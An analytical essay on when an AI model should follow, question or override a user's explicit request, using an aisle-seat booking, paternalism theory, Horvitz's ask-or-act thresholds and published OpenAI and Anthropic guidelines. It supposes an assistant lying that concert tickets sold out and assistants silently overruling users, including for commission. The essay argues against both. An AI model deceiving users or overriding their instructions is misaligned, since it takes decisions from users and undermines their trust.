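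But Carl's refusal is one consideration, perhaps the weightiest, that someone else weighs in deciding what is good for him. Bob's refusal means that his doctor no longer has to weigh what is good for him. Groll imagines a doctor who tells Bob that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he asked for but still has grounds for complaint, because the decision wasn't hers to make.

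Groll contrasts this kind of authority with an expert's. People have no reason to believe an expert's claim once they know it is false, but they can still have a reason to follow an instruction even when it will do no good. A decorator who is sure dark green will make a bedroom gloomy still has a reason to use it if the owner asks.

Like a patient's written directive, the traveller's request for an aisle seat is both evidence and an instruction. A strong enough prediction can outweigh the evidence, but if Groll is right, no prediction about what would be good for the traveller can outweigh the instruction. An assistant that obeys him only because it predicts he would otherwise be annoyed treats him like Carl, and will book him a window seat whenever the predicted annoyance is low enough.

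It is less clear what gives a person this authority. The most obvious explanation, a right to decide, does not easily fit a case Groll describes. An employer named Eleanor bans trans fats from the company canteen for her workers' own good, although all of them have told her they oppose the ban. Many people would think this wrong, even though it is her canteen and Groll thinks the same ban would not be wrong if she wanted to cut costs.

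The traveller has a stronger claim than Eleanor's workers, since it is his trip and the assistant is there to act for him. But his authority doesn't have to be absolute. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul, 2022) discusses a version of Groll's view in which overriding a competent adult for her own good always violates a right and is therefore wrong "pro tanto", meaning that the violation always counts against the action but can be outweighed.

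### If the prediction were perfect

If an assistant could predict without error which seat the traveller would enjoy more and which he would choose after careful thought, it would have no missing features, and Mill's argument from knowledge would no longer apply. Raz's requirement that people can recognise an authority would be easier to meet once the assistant had a long public record of being right. Raz's exemption for decisions that people need to make for themselves would still apply, and so would Groll's argument, because neither depends on the assistant making mistakes.

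Perfect prediction would also weaken the argument for overruling, because people have preferences about who makes their decisions. Participants in the PRISM-X experiment found assistants that rely on what users say more acceptable than assistants that infer what users want. If the traveller would, on reflection, want the assistant to book what he asks for, a perfect predictor would predict that too. Serving his preferences would then mean following his instruction, even on a flight when he would be more comfortable by the window. The argument would support overruling only people who want an assistant to overrule them, and they could tell it to choose.

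This conclusion is harder to reach when the stakes are large. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes Fatima, who loves loud live music and has ignored her doctors' warnings that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. She is keen to see a band tonight. Suppose her assistant knows for certain that the concert will deafen her and that she will wish she had stayed at home. It could keep her from going by falsely telling her that the tickets have sold out.

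If only outcomes matter, the assistant should lie, since Fatima would keep her hearing and might never find out. Anyone who thinks the decision is hers should object, and better prediction can't settle that disagreement. But her doctors told her only that she *may* lose her hearing. A forecast made with certainty would be new information, and if the assistant shared it, she might well buy earplugs.

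*The Intercepted Self*, a 2025 conference paper by Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, argues that assistants that anticipate what people want may "intercept" their users' initiatives, a worry that grows as prediction improves. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people fully own an action only if they endorse the desire behind it, so an addict who wishes he had no craving doesn't fully own his drug-taking. The paper asks whether a user can own a plan that an assistant has predicted and carried out for him, or will blame the machine when the plan goes wrong.

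This worry seems fairly weak when the user had no view beforehand. If an assistant orders a man a dish at a new restaurant and he is glad it did, he can endorse the choice afterwards. The worry is stronger when the assistant overrules the user, because it stops him from doing something he already intended to do. Schiller and colleagues also quote a definition by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, which says that an assistant acts in line with its user's expectations, partly by avoiding actions that would surprise him. A traveller who asked for an aisle seat would be surprised to get a window seat.

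Schiller and colleagues also suggest that an assistant built to predict people well could make them more predictable, by reinforcing their existing preferences. They give no evidence that this happens, but an assistant that overruled users could easily cause it. If the assistant turned every request for the aisle into a window booking, the traveller's record would show ten, eleven and then twelve window flights, and the model would seem more accurate each time. He would never find out whether he liked the aisle, and nobody could use his bookings to check whether the model was right.

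### Slips and misunderstandings

It sometimes seems right for a machine to ignore what a person has told it to do. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. The car shouldn't allow this, though it should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow. They also mention software that corrected programmers' errors by working out what they had intended to write, an idea from 1970 called "Do What I Mean".

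Soft paternalism means protecting people from choices that aren't fully their own, for example because they are confused or misinformed. Hard paternalism overrides the choices of competent adults. Mill's example of the soft kind is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide.

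Correcting a slip hardly counts as overruling. If the traveller types "ailse" and the assistant books an aisle seat, it departs from his exact words, but he would agree at once that this was what he meant. With a misunderstanding, he means what he says but wouldn't say it if he knew more, as when he asks for a seat in row 20 without knowing that it doesn't recline. The assistant may be able to predict which seat he would choose if he knew, but there is usually time to tell him, so it needn't act on that prediction.

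An assistant could wrongly treat any surprising choice as a misunderstanding. Ludwig and colleagues cite research on New York court summonses for minor offences. In one analysis, 47% of recipients failed to appear, and the courts threatened arrest because they assumed people were choosing not to come. A clearer form reduced the failures by 7 percentage points, so some people had misunderstood the old one, but about 40% still didn't appear. The researchers could learn how many had misunderstood only by explaining the summons better and seeing what people did.

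Carl's confusion about where he is and his failure to grasp the risks are the evidence that he is incompetent. His refusal of the operation isn't, since Bob refuses it too. This suggests that before an assistant overrules a user, it should have some evidence of a mistake besides the low probability its model gave the request. If the traveller asks for a flight on 3 March and his calendar lists the conference on 3 April, he has probably got the month wrong. His nine window bookings make a request for the aisle unusual, but they are poor evidence that it is a mistake.

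### Commitments people make in advance

An assistant might also seem to overrule someone who has asked it to hold her to a plan. The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi tested a savings scheme called Save More Tomorrow, in which workers agree to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Suppose a woman earns $3,000 a month, saves 4% of it and keeps $2,880. She agrees to save 7% after her next rise, which takes her pay to $3,105. She then saves $217 a month instead of $120 and keeps about $2,888, so she never has to live on less than before. (These figures ignore tax.)

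According to Ludwig and colleagues, 286 of the first 315 workers approached wanted to talk to the scheme's financial adviser. Of those who met him, 28% increased their savings immediately, 56% chose to do so at their next pay rise, and 16% did neither.

When her pay rise arrives, the woman may feel like spending it. The scheme saves part of it anyway, following the only instruction she has given. She can also change this default, and if her employer stops when she asks, nobody has overruled her.

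If the employer refused to stop, it would be going against what she now says, but a refusal can carry out a person's own decision. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, note that competent people can waive their claims against interference by giving consent. Suppose the man who is trying to eat less takeaway food tells his assistant at breakfast, "Don't order me anything after ten, whatever I say then." At eleven he asks for a pizza. The assistant can't follow both instructions, and he has already told it to ignore the later one. If he had only said that he was trying to cut down, he wouldn't have given it permission to refuse, even if it predicted that he would have agreed to such a rule.

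People can misjudge their future circumstances. The man may have missed dinner because he was at the hospital with his son. Mill argued that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up altogether, and a commitment that no later request can end raises a milder version of the same problem. One solution is to require a day's notice to cancel the rule, so that the man could cancel it in advance but not while he was craving a pizza. He might still go hungry that night, but the rule could end the next day.

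The success of Save More Tomorrow also owed something to an adviser who didn't insist on his software's answer. In his account, quoted by Ludwig and colleagues, the software usually recommended the largest contribution the pension plan allowed, but he had found that the average worker who hears such a figure "shuts down and does nothing". So he first asked each worker about their willingness to save, and most told him at once that they could barely make ends meet. He then recommended an increase of no more than 5 percent, unless the worker was willing to go higher straight away. The software's figure may have been sensible for retirement, but it didn't account for what workers could afford that month.

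Automatic enrolment, by contrast, pushes everyone to save more unless they opt out. More than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 say they wish they had saved more, so the push is often right. But Ludwig and colleagues point out that someone facing eviction may need to save less.

### When the predictor's owner profits

A company that runs an assistant may gain or lose from what its users choose. Suppose window seats cost £12 more and the company earns a commission on them. Under Raz's theory, the traveller then has less reason to follow the assistant's directives, because those directives have to rest on reasons that apply to the traveller, and the company's commission isn't one of them.

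An accurate model doesn't solve this problem, because the company can decide when to act on its predictions. Suppose that in 200 bookings, an assistant predicts that the user would prefer a different seat from the one they asked for. The predicted seat costs £12 more in 100 of these bookings and £12 less in the other 100. The assistant is right 60% of the time in both groups.

If the assistant overrules users only when it predicts that they would prefer the more expensive seat, it will be right in 60 of those 100 cases, so each decision looks defensible. But users will pay £1,200 more in total, and none of the 60 who would have preferred a cheaper seat will get one. A test of the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal this. Someone would have to compare the cases where the assistant overruled users with those where it didn't.

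Ludwig and colleagues say that firms already exploit people's biases and find new ways to do it faster than regulators can respond. For example, regulations required credit card companies to tell customers how much to pay each month to clear their balance in three years. This had little effect, perhaps because the companies put the figure on monthly statements instead of where customers paid the bill.

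The researchers hope that AI systems will protect people from such tactics. They had a language model rewrite two credit card offers with the most important terms at the top, but they didn't test whether people then chose better cards. It would also matter who controlled the assistant, because a bank that wanted customers to overlook late fees could use the same system to find the ones they were likely to miss.

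A conflict of interest is more harmful when an assistant can overrule the user than when it can only give him biased advice. A user can refuse biased advice, and if enough users refuse it, the company has a reason to improve it. He loses this protection if the assistant acts against his instructions. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a good reason to let the user decide when the assistant's owner would profit from overruling him.

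An assistant that charges users a subscription and earns no commissions has less reason to steer them towards more expensive seats, but its owner still gains if they come to depend on it. A record showing what the traveller asked for beside what he got would at least let him notice if the assistant's corrections always cost him more.

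## Should an assistant mention its inference or act on it?

An assistant that leaves the choice of seat to the traveller can still tell him that it expected him to want the window. Surfacing an inference means telling the user about it, or asking about it, and letting him decide. When the traveller asks for an aisle seat, the assistant has five options:

- Do as told. It books the aisle and doesn't mention the window.
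- Do as told and mention the inference. It books the aisle and adds, "You took the window on nine of your last ten flights. You can still switch for free until tomorrow."
- Ask first. It says, "Aisle this time, or the window?" and books nothing until he replies.
- Act on the inference and say so. It books the window, tells him, and offers to change it.
- Act on the inference silently. It books the window, and he finds out when he boards.

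The last two options both overrule him, though if the assistant books the window and tells him, he can undo it if he reads the message in time. If his phone is off all day, he is left with the window seat, whereas an assistant that booked the aisle and mentioned the window would still have got him the seat he asked for.

The choice is easier when a user's instruction leaves something out. If he asks for a flight and doesn't mention a seat, the assistant can sensibly choose a window seat based on his past bookings and tell him it did.

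### When a question is worth the interruption

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz described a way for software to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. His example was LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or schedule a meeting. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from what each user did. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked whether she wanted help when it was higher, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment when it was higher still.

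Horvitz assigns a value to each possible outcome for the user, such as the program acting when she wants help or acting when she doesn't, and weights that value by the outcome's probability. Asking usually annoys her less than an unwanted action but helps her less than a wanted one. This produces two thresholds for the probability that she wants help. The program should ask above the lower threshold and act above the higher one.

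A simplified version fits the aisle seat. Let *p* be the probability that the traveller really wants the window, although he asked for the aisle. *B* is the gain from giving him the window if he wants it, *L* is the loss from giving it to him if he doesn't, and *c* is the cost of asking him. Doing as told scores 0. If he always answers questions correctly, the other two options are worth:

- acting silently = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*
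- asking first = *pB* − *c*

Asking gets him the window whenever he wants it and avoids the loss when he doesn't, but it costs *c* every time.

Suppose acting on a correct inference benefits the user by 10 (*B*), acting on a wrong one harms them by 20 (*L*), and the bother of being asked takes away 1 (*c*). If the probability that the inference is correct (*p*) is 0.8, acting silently is worth 8 − 4 = 4 and asking is worth 8 − 1 = 7. If *p* is 0.98, acting silently is worth 9.8 − 0.4 = 9.4 and asking is worth 9.8 − 1 = 8.8, so the assistant would do slightly better by not asking.

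The expressions for asking and acting both contain *pB*, which cancels, so asking is better than acting when (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, or *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*. Asking is better than doing as told when *pB* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*B*. With these numbers, the assistant should ask when *p* is between 0.10 and 0.95.

| Chance that he wants the window | Do as told | Ask first | Act silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | −18.5 |
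| 0.50 | 0 | 4 | −5 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

The range shrinks as questions become more burdensome. If *c* is 5, perhaps because he is driving, asking is best only when *p* is between 0.50 and 0.75. Once *c* reaches *BL*/(*B* + *L*), or about 6.7 here, asking is never the best option.

An assistant could easily use the wrong *p*. In the earlier example, the traveller's request for the aisle cut the chance that he wanted the window from 0.9 to 0.155. Acting silently is then worth −15.3, but an assistant that still used 0.9 would value it at 7. Asking is worth 0.55. So the assistant should not change the booking silently, even if his right to decide is given no weight, and asking is only slightly better than doing as told. If the inconvenience of asking were 2 instead of 1, the assistant should simply do as told.

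The assistant could do better by booking the aisle and mentioning the window than by asking, because he doesn't have to reply. Suppose reading the extra sentence makes him worse off by 0.2, and he would switch 80% of the time when he wants the window. Mentioning it is then worth 0.155 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2, or about 1.04. This works only if he can change the booking cheaply. If he can't, the assistant has to ask before it pays.

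Timing also affects how disruptive a question is. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is worse when someone is concentrating on another task, and that failing to help is worse when they are in a hurry. His team recorded how long several LookOut users spent on an email before they opened the calendar. Users spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited until the user had probably finished reading before it offered help. An assistant could save its question about the seat until the traveller has finished describing the trip.

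### Adding the cost of being overruled

LookOut offered help that nobody had asked for or refused. When it opened a calendar by mistake, it got in the user's way, but it didn't go against anything she had said. An assistant that books a window seat for a man who asked for an aisle seat is going against his request. The calculation doesn't account for that difference, and neither did the comparison of obedient and inferring robots.

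One way to include it is to subtract a penalty for him, *R*, whenever the assistant goes against his instruction, even if it is right about the seat. Acting silently is then worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *R*, and asking is better when (1 − *p*)*L* + *R* > *c*. If *R* is greater than *c*, asking is better for every value of *p*, including 1. With *R* at 3 and *p* at 0.98, the value of acting silently falls from 9.4 to 6.4, below the 8.8 for asking. So if being overruled bothers him more than a short question does, the assistant should never act silently when it could ask.

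A larger benefit *B* raises the value of asking and of acting by the same amount, so the high stakes that people often cite to defend overruling the user don't favor it over asking. They are a reason to ask even when the assistant is fairly sure that the user meant what he said.

That argument has a gap, because it assumes that he will accept a correct inference once he hears it. Fatima, who wants to go to the concert that will damage her hearing, might listen to her assistant's warning and go anyway. Asking her would then not produce the benefit, and the calculation would favour deceiving her if *B* outweighed *R*.

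Anyone who thinks the decision belongs to the user will say that *R* shouldn't be weighed against benefits at all, since a big enough benefit could always outweigh it. They can still use Horvitz's method if the assistant follows a fixed rule against overruling people and uses the calculation only to choose between doing as told, mentioning its inference and asking. This seems a better design than estimating *R* for each user, because an assistant that underestimated it would overrule people who minded a great deal.

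### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Two of the largest developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to its models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to look beyond the literal words of a request. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction and to use the user's history when available.

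They also limit what a model may do about a goal the user hasn't stated. In OpenAI's example, a user is having trouble with a colleague. The assistant may suggest ways to approach him, but must never message him on its own initiative. In Anthropic's example, a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug. Claude should point out other bugs it notices, because the programmer presumably wants the whole program to work, but it needn't fix them. This is similar to booking the aisle seat and mentioning the window seat.

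Anthropic warns Claude against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. "Book me an aisle seat" isn't ambiguous, even if it is unusual for this traveller, so this guidance gives Claude little reason to question him.

OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to his request. In one passage, the company says models should typically ignore instructions that don't apply, including those the model suspects are mistaken. Taken alone, this could allow a model to disregard the word "aisle". But in another passage, which deals directly with mistakes such as a user leaving out a "not", OpenAI tells the model to lean towards asking before it does anything costly. A model that follows the second passage would ask the traveller about the seat if it suspected a slip, rather than book the window.

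The two companies mostly agree on autonomy. An OpenAI model may politely push back but should respect the user's final decision. Claude can voice concerns about how a programmer wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it that way. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants models to follow an order of priority among instructions, even when some people would dislike the result, because it values human autonomy.

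OpenAI is stricter about models that take actions in the world, such as booking a trip. The user and the assistant first agree on what the assistant may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop and check with the user. The assistant may not go beyond this without approval, even when that seems best for the user. Anthropic generally prefers to rely on Claude's judgement. It wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, so Claude must judge where concern becomes paternalism. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. An auditor could easily check whether an assistant booked a seat outside the agreed plan, but would find it harder to decide whether its advice about the seat was paternalistic.

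Neither company lets users decide everything. OpenAI's models put the product developer's instructions ahead of the user's, and Claude generally gives such businesses more trust than users, though businesses can't take some things away from users. One of OpenAI's examples is a shop whose assistant steers customers back to the shop's own products. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models as a goal of their own, but an airline using one of the models could still have it promote the airline's seats.

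These OpenAI rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later editions from December 2025 and August 2026, which added principles for teenage users, clarified how to handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about what a model can do. The notes list no change to the rules on asking users or staying within an agreed plan, but they also mention small edits without describing them.

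Both companies admit that publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a set of tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's rules. Such tests can show whether a model asks when OpenAI wants it to, but not whether users are better off for being asked. To find out, a travel company could randomly assign customers who make unusual requests to one of three assistants: one that does as it's told, one that mentions its inference, and one that asks. It could then compare how often customers in each group change their seats and how comfortable they say they were on the flight.

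### Questions that feel intrusive

Mentioning an inference respects the user's right to decide, but people may not like what it reveals. At his clinic, Blashki asked an AI assistant about a child's rash. It gave him a sensible answer, then asked whether the child was one of his patients or one of his grandchildren. He was taken aback that the assistant had remembered he has grandchildren.

The question was relevant, since a doctor may want different help with a relative than with a patient. But the assistant could have learned the same thing without mentioning the grandchildren by asking, "Is this a patient or someone you know?" Mentioning them could have been awkward if a patient had been looking at the screen.

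However, an assistant that stopped mentioning what it remembered would still remember it. If it quietly assumed that the child was a grandchild and simplified its answer, Blashki might never know why the answer was so basic, and he couldn't correct the assumption. Some of the discomfort is about the memory rather than the question. A user who learns that his assistant has stored facts about his family can at least decide whether he wants them stored.

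Inferences about someone's state of mind are more sensitive than facts about their family. Blashki imagines an assistant noticing that a user has asked more about stress and sleep over the past three months, then asking, "Are you doing okay?" As a clinician, he is excited that such a system could catch warning signs before the person does, but he stresses that these inferences are only interpretations.

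Many of the assistant's inferences that a user is struggling would be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are struggling, and the assistant correctly flags 40 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 who are fine. Only 40 of the 135 flagged users, or about 30%, are struggling. A gentle question could still be worthwhile, because asking is better than staying silent whenever the probability that the user is struggling, *p*, is above *c*/*B*, where *c* is the harm of bothering someone who is fine and *B* is the benefit of reaching someone in trouble. If *B* is 50 times *c*, that threshold is only 2%. But if the assistant acted on its inference by writing to the user's daughter, it would alarm her unnecessarily about 70% of the time.

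### Questions that change the answer

Asking about a preference can also create it. Blashki worries that people adopt outside descriptions of themselves, especially when the source seems authoritative. Evidence from ratings is consistent with this, since a made-up prediction shifted people's opinions of a sitcom episode they had already watched. The traveller may not have thought about the window until the assistant offered it, and may then say "oh, the window's fine" because the assistant seems to expect that answer.

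The calculation so far assumed that he always answers correctly. Let *a* be the chance that he accepts the window when he really wants it, and *f* the chance that he accepts it when he doesn't. Asking is then worth:

*paB* − (1 − *p*)*fL* − *c*

Suppose *a* is 0.9, *f* is 0.1, and the chance that he wants the window is 0.155, as before. Asking is worth 1.4 − 1.7 − 1 = −1.3, so the assistant would do better not to ask. Asking is worthwhile only if *f* is below about 2.3%. When a request is probably correct, the assistant can do harm by questioning it even if it talks very few people out of what they want.

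The size of *f* surely depends on the person and the decision. A man with a sore knee is unlikely to give up his aisle seat because of one question, but someone choosing between two hotels she knows little about may have no settled preference to keep her from being swayed.

Repeated questions make this worse. If he has a 10% chance of giving in each time, independently, the chance that he gives in at least once over five flights is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An assistant that stored his one "yes" as proof that he prefers the window would be misreading it, because he said it only out of fatigue.

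Together, the questions also make it a little harder for him to change his habits than to keep them, even if each one is polite and reasonable. The assistant asks "are you sure?" only when he wants the aisle, because he usually chooses the window. A woman who has recently stopped drinking would have good reason to resent an assistant that asked, every time she ordered groceries, whether she had forgotten her usual wine.

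### How to ask, and how often

Some wordings should influence people less than others. A traveller can check a statement like "You took the window on nine of your last ten flights", but the Forer effect makes people too ready to accept a verdict like "You're really a window person". The assistant should also admit when it is unsure. In the sitcom experiment, a prediction had no clear effect when people heard that the system was in its early stages. An assistant that says "this is only a guess from your past bookings" may therefore have less influence than one that sounds certain, though the experiment did not test seat choices.

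The assistant can sometimes avoid stating its guess. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a meeting was on, it showed the whole week and let the user pick, because Horvitz thought it better to do less and get it right. A travel assistant could similarly show a seat map with the aisle seat already selected. The traveller would see that the window seat was free and could take it with one tap, without having to defend his request.

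The assistant can also accept the instruction and ask how long it applies: "I've booked the aisle. Should I do that in future, or just for this flight?" This doesn't suggest that he has made a mistake, and his answer, which might be "Just until my knee's better," tells the assistant what it needs to know for the next booking.

OpenAI warns that users who are often asked to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything out of habit. That would raise *f* for important questions too, because a user who has approved a dozen small requests without reading them may approve a £900 fare the same way. OpenAI's remedy is to settle the main uncertainties together at the start. In its example, a user asks an assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant sends a single list with the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24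 hours. The list also includes its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, which the user can correct in the same reply.

An assistant may not need to ask some questions if it shows a plan that the user can interrupt. OpenAI introduced a version of this in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show its plan at the start so that users can redirect it while it works. Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on teasing phrases such as "If you want…". The change suggests that too many offers of more help can become tiresome, though OpenAI didn't publish figures on how often such offers had been useful.

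Developers could check whether their assistant asks too much by counting how often its questions change what it does. With the numbers used for the aisle seat, a question has to change the booking at least one time in ten to be worth asking, since *c*/*B* is 0.1. If only three questions in a hundred change anything, the assistant should ask fewer. A high rate of changes may partly reflect users giving in to the suggestion, so the developers would also need to check whether people who changed their minds were glad afterwards. They should also look at what prompts the questions, since urgency was a poor guide in the email-drafting study.

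Once the traveller has said no, the assistant should raise the point again only if it has a new reason. A change in his circumstances would count, such as a fourteen-hour flight when all his earlier aisle seats were on short ones, but another window booking by his wife on the same account wouldn't. If he ignores the question, the assistant should treat his silence as a no and book what he asked for. The talking version of LookOut handled silence in a similar way. An animated character asked the question, waited for a while, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

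People also differ in how much they mind questions, so it makes sense to let them choose. LookOut's users could set their own thresholds for when it asked and when it acted. The traveller might tell his assistant never to ask about his seat, but always to check before buying a ticket he can't change. Such a rule is explicit personalisation, which people in the PRISM-X experiment preferred.
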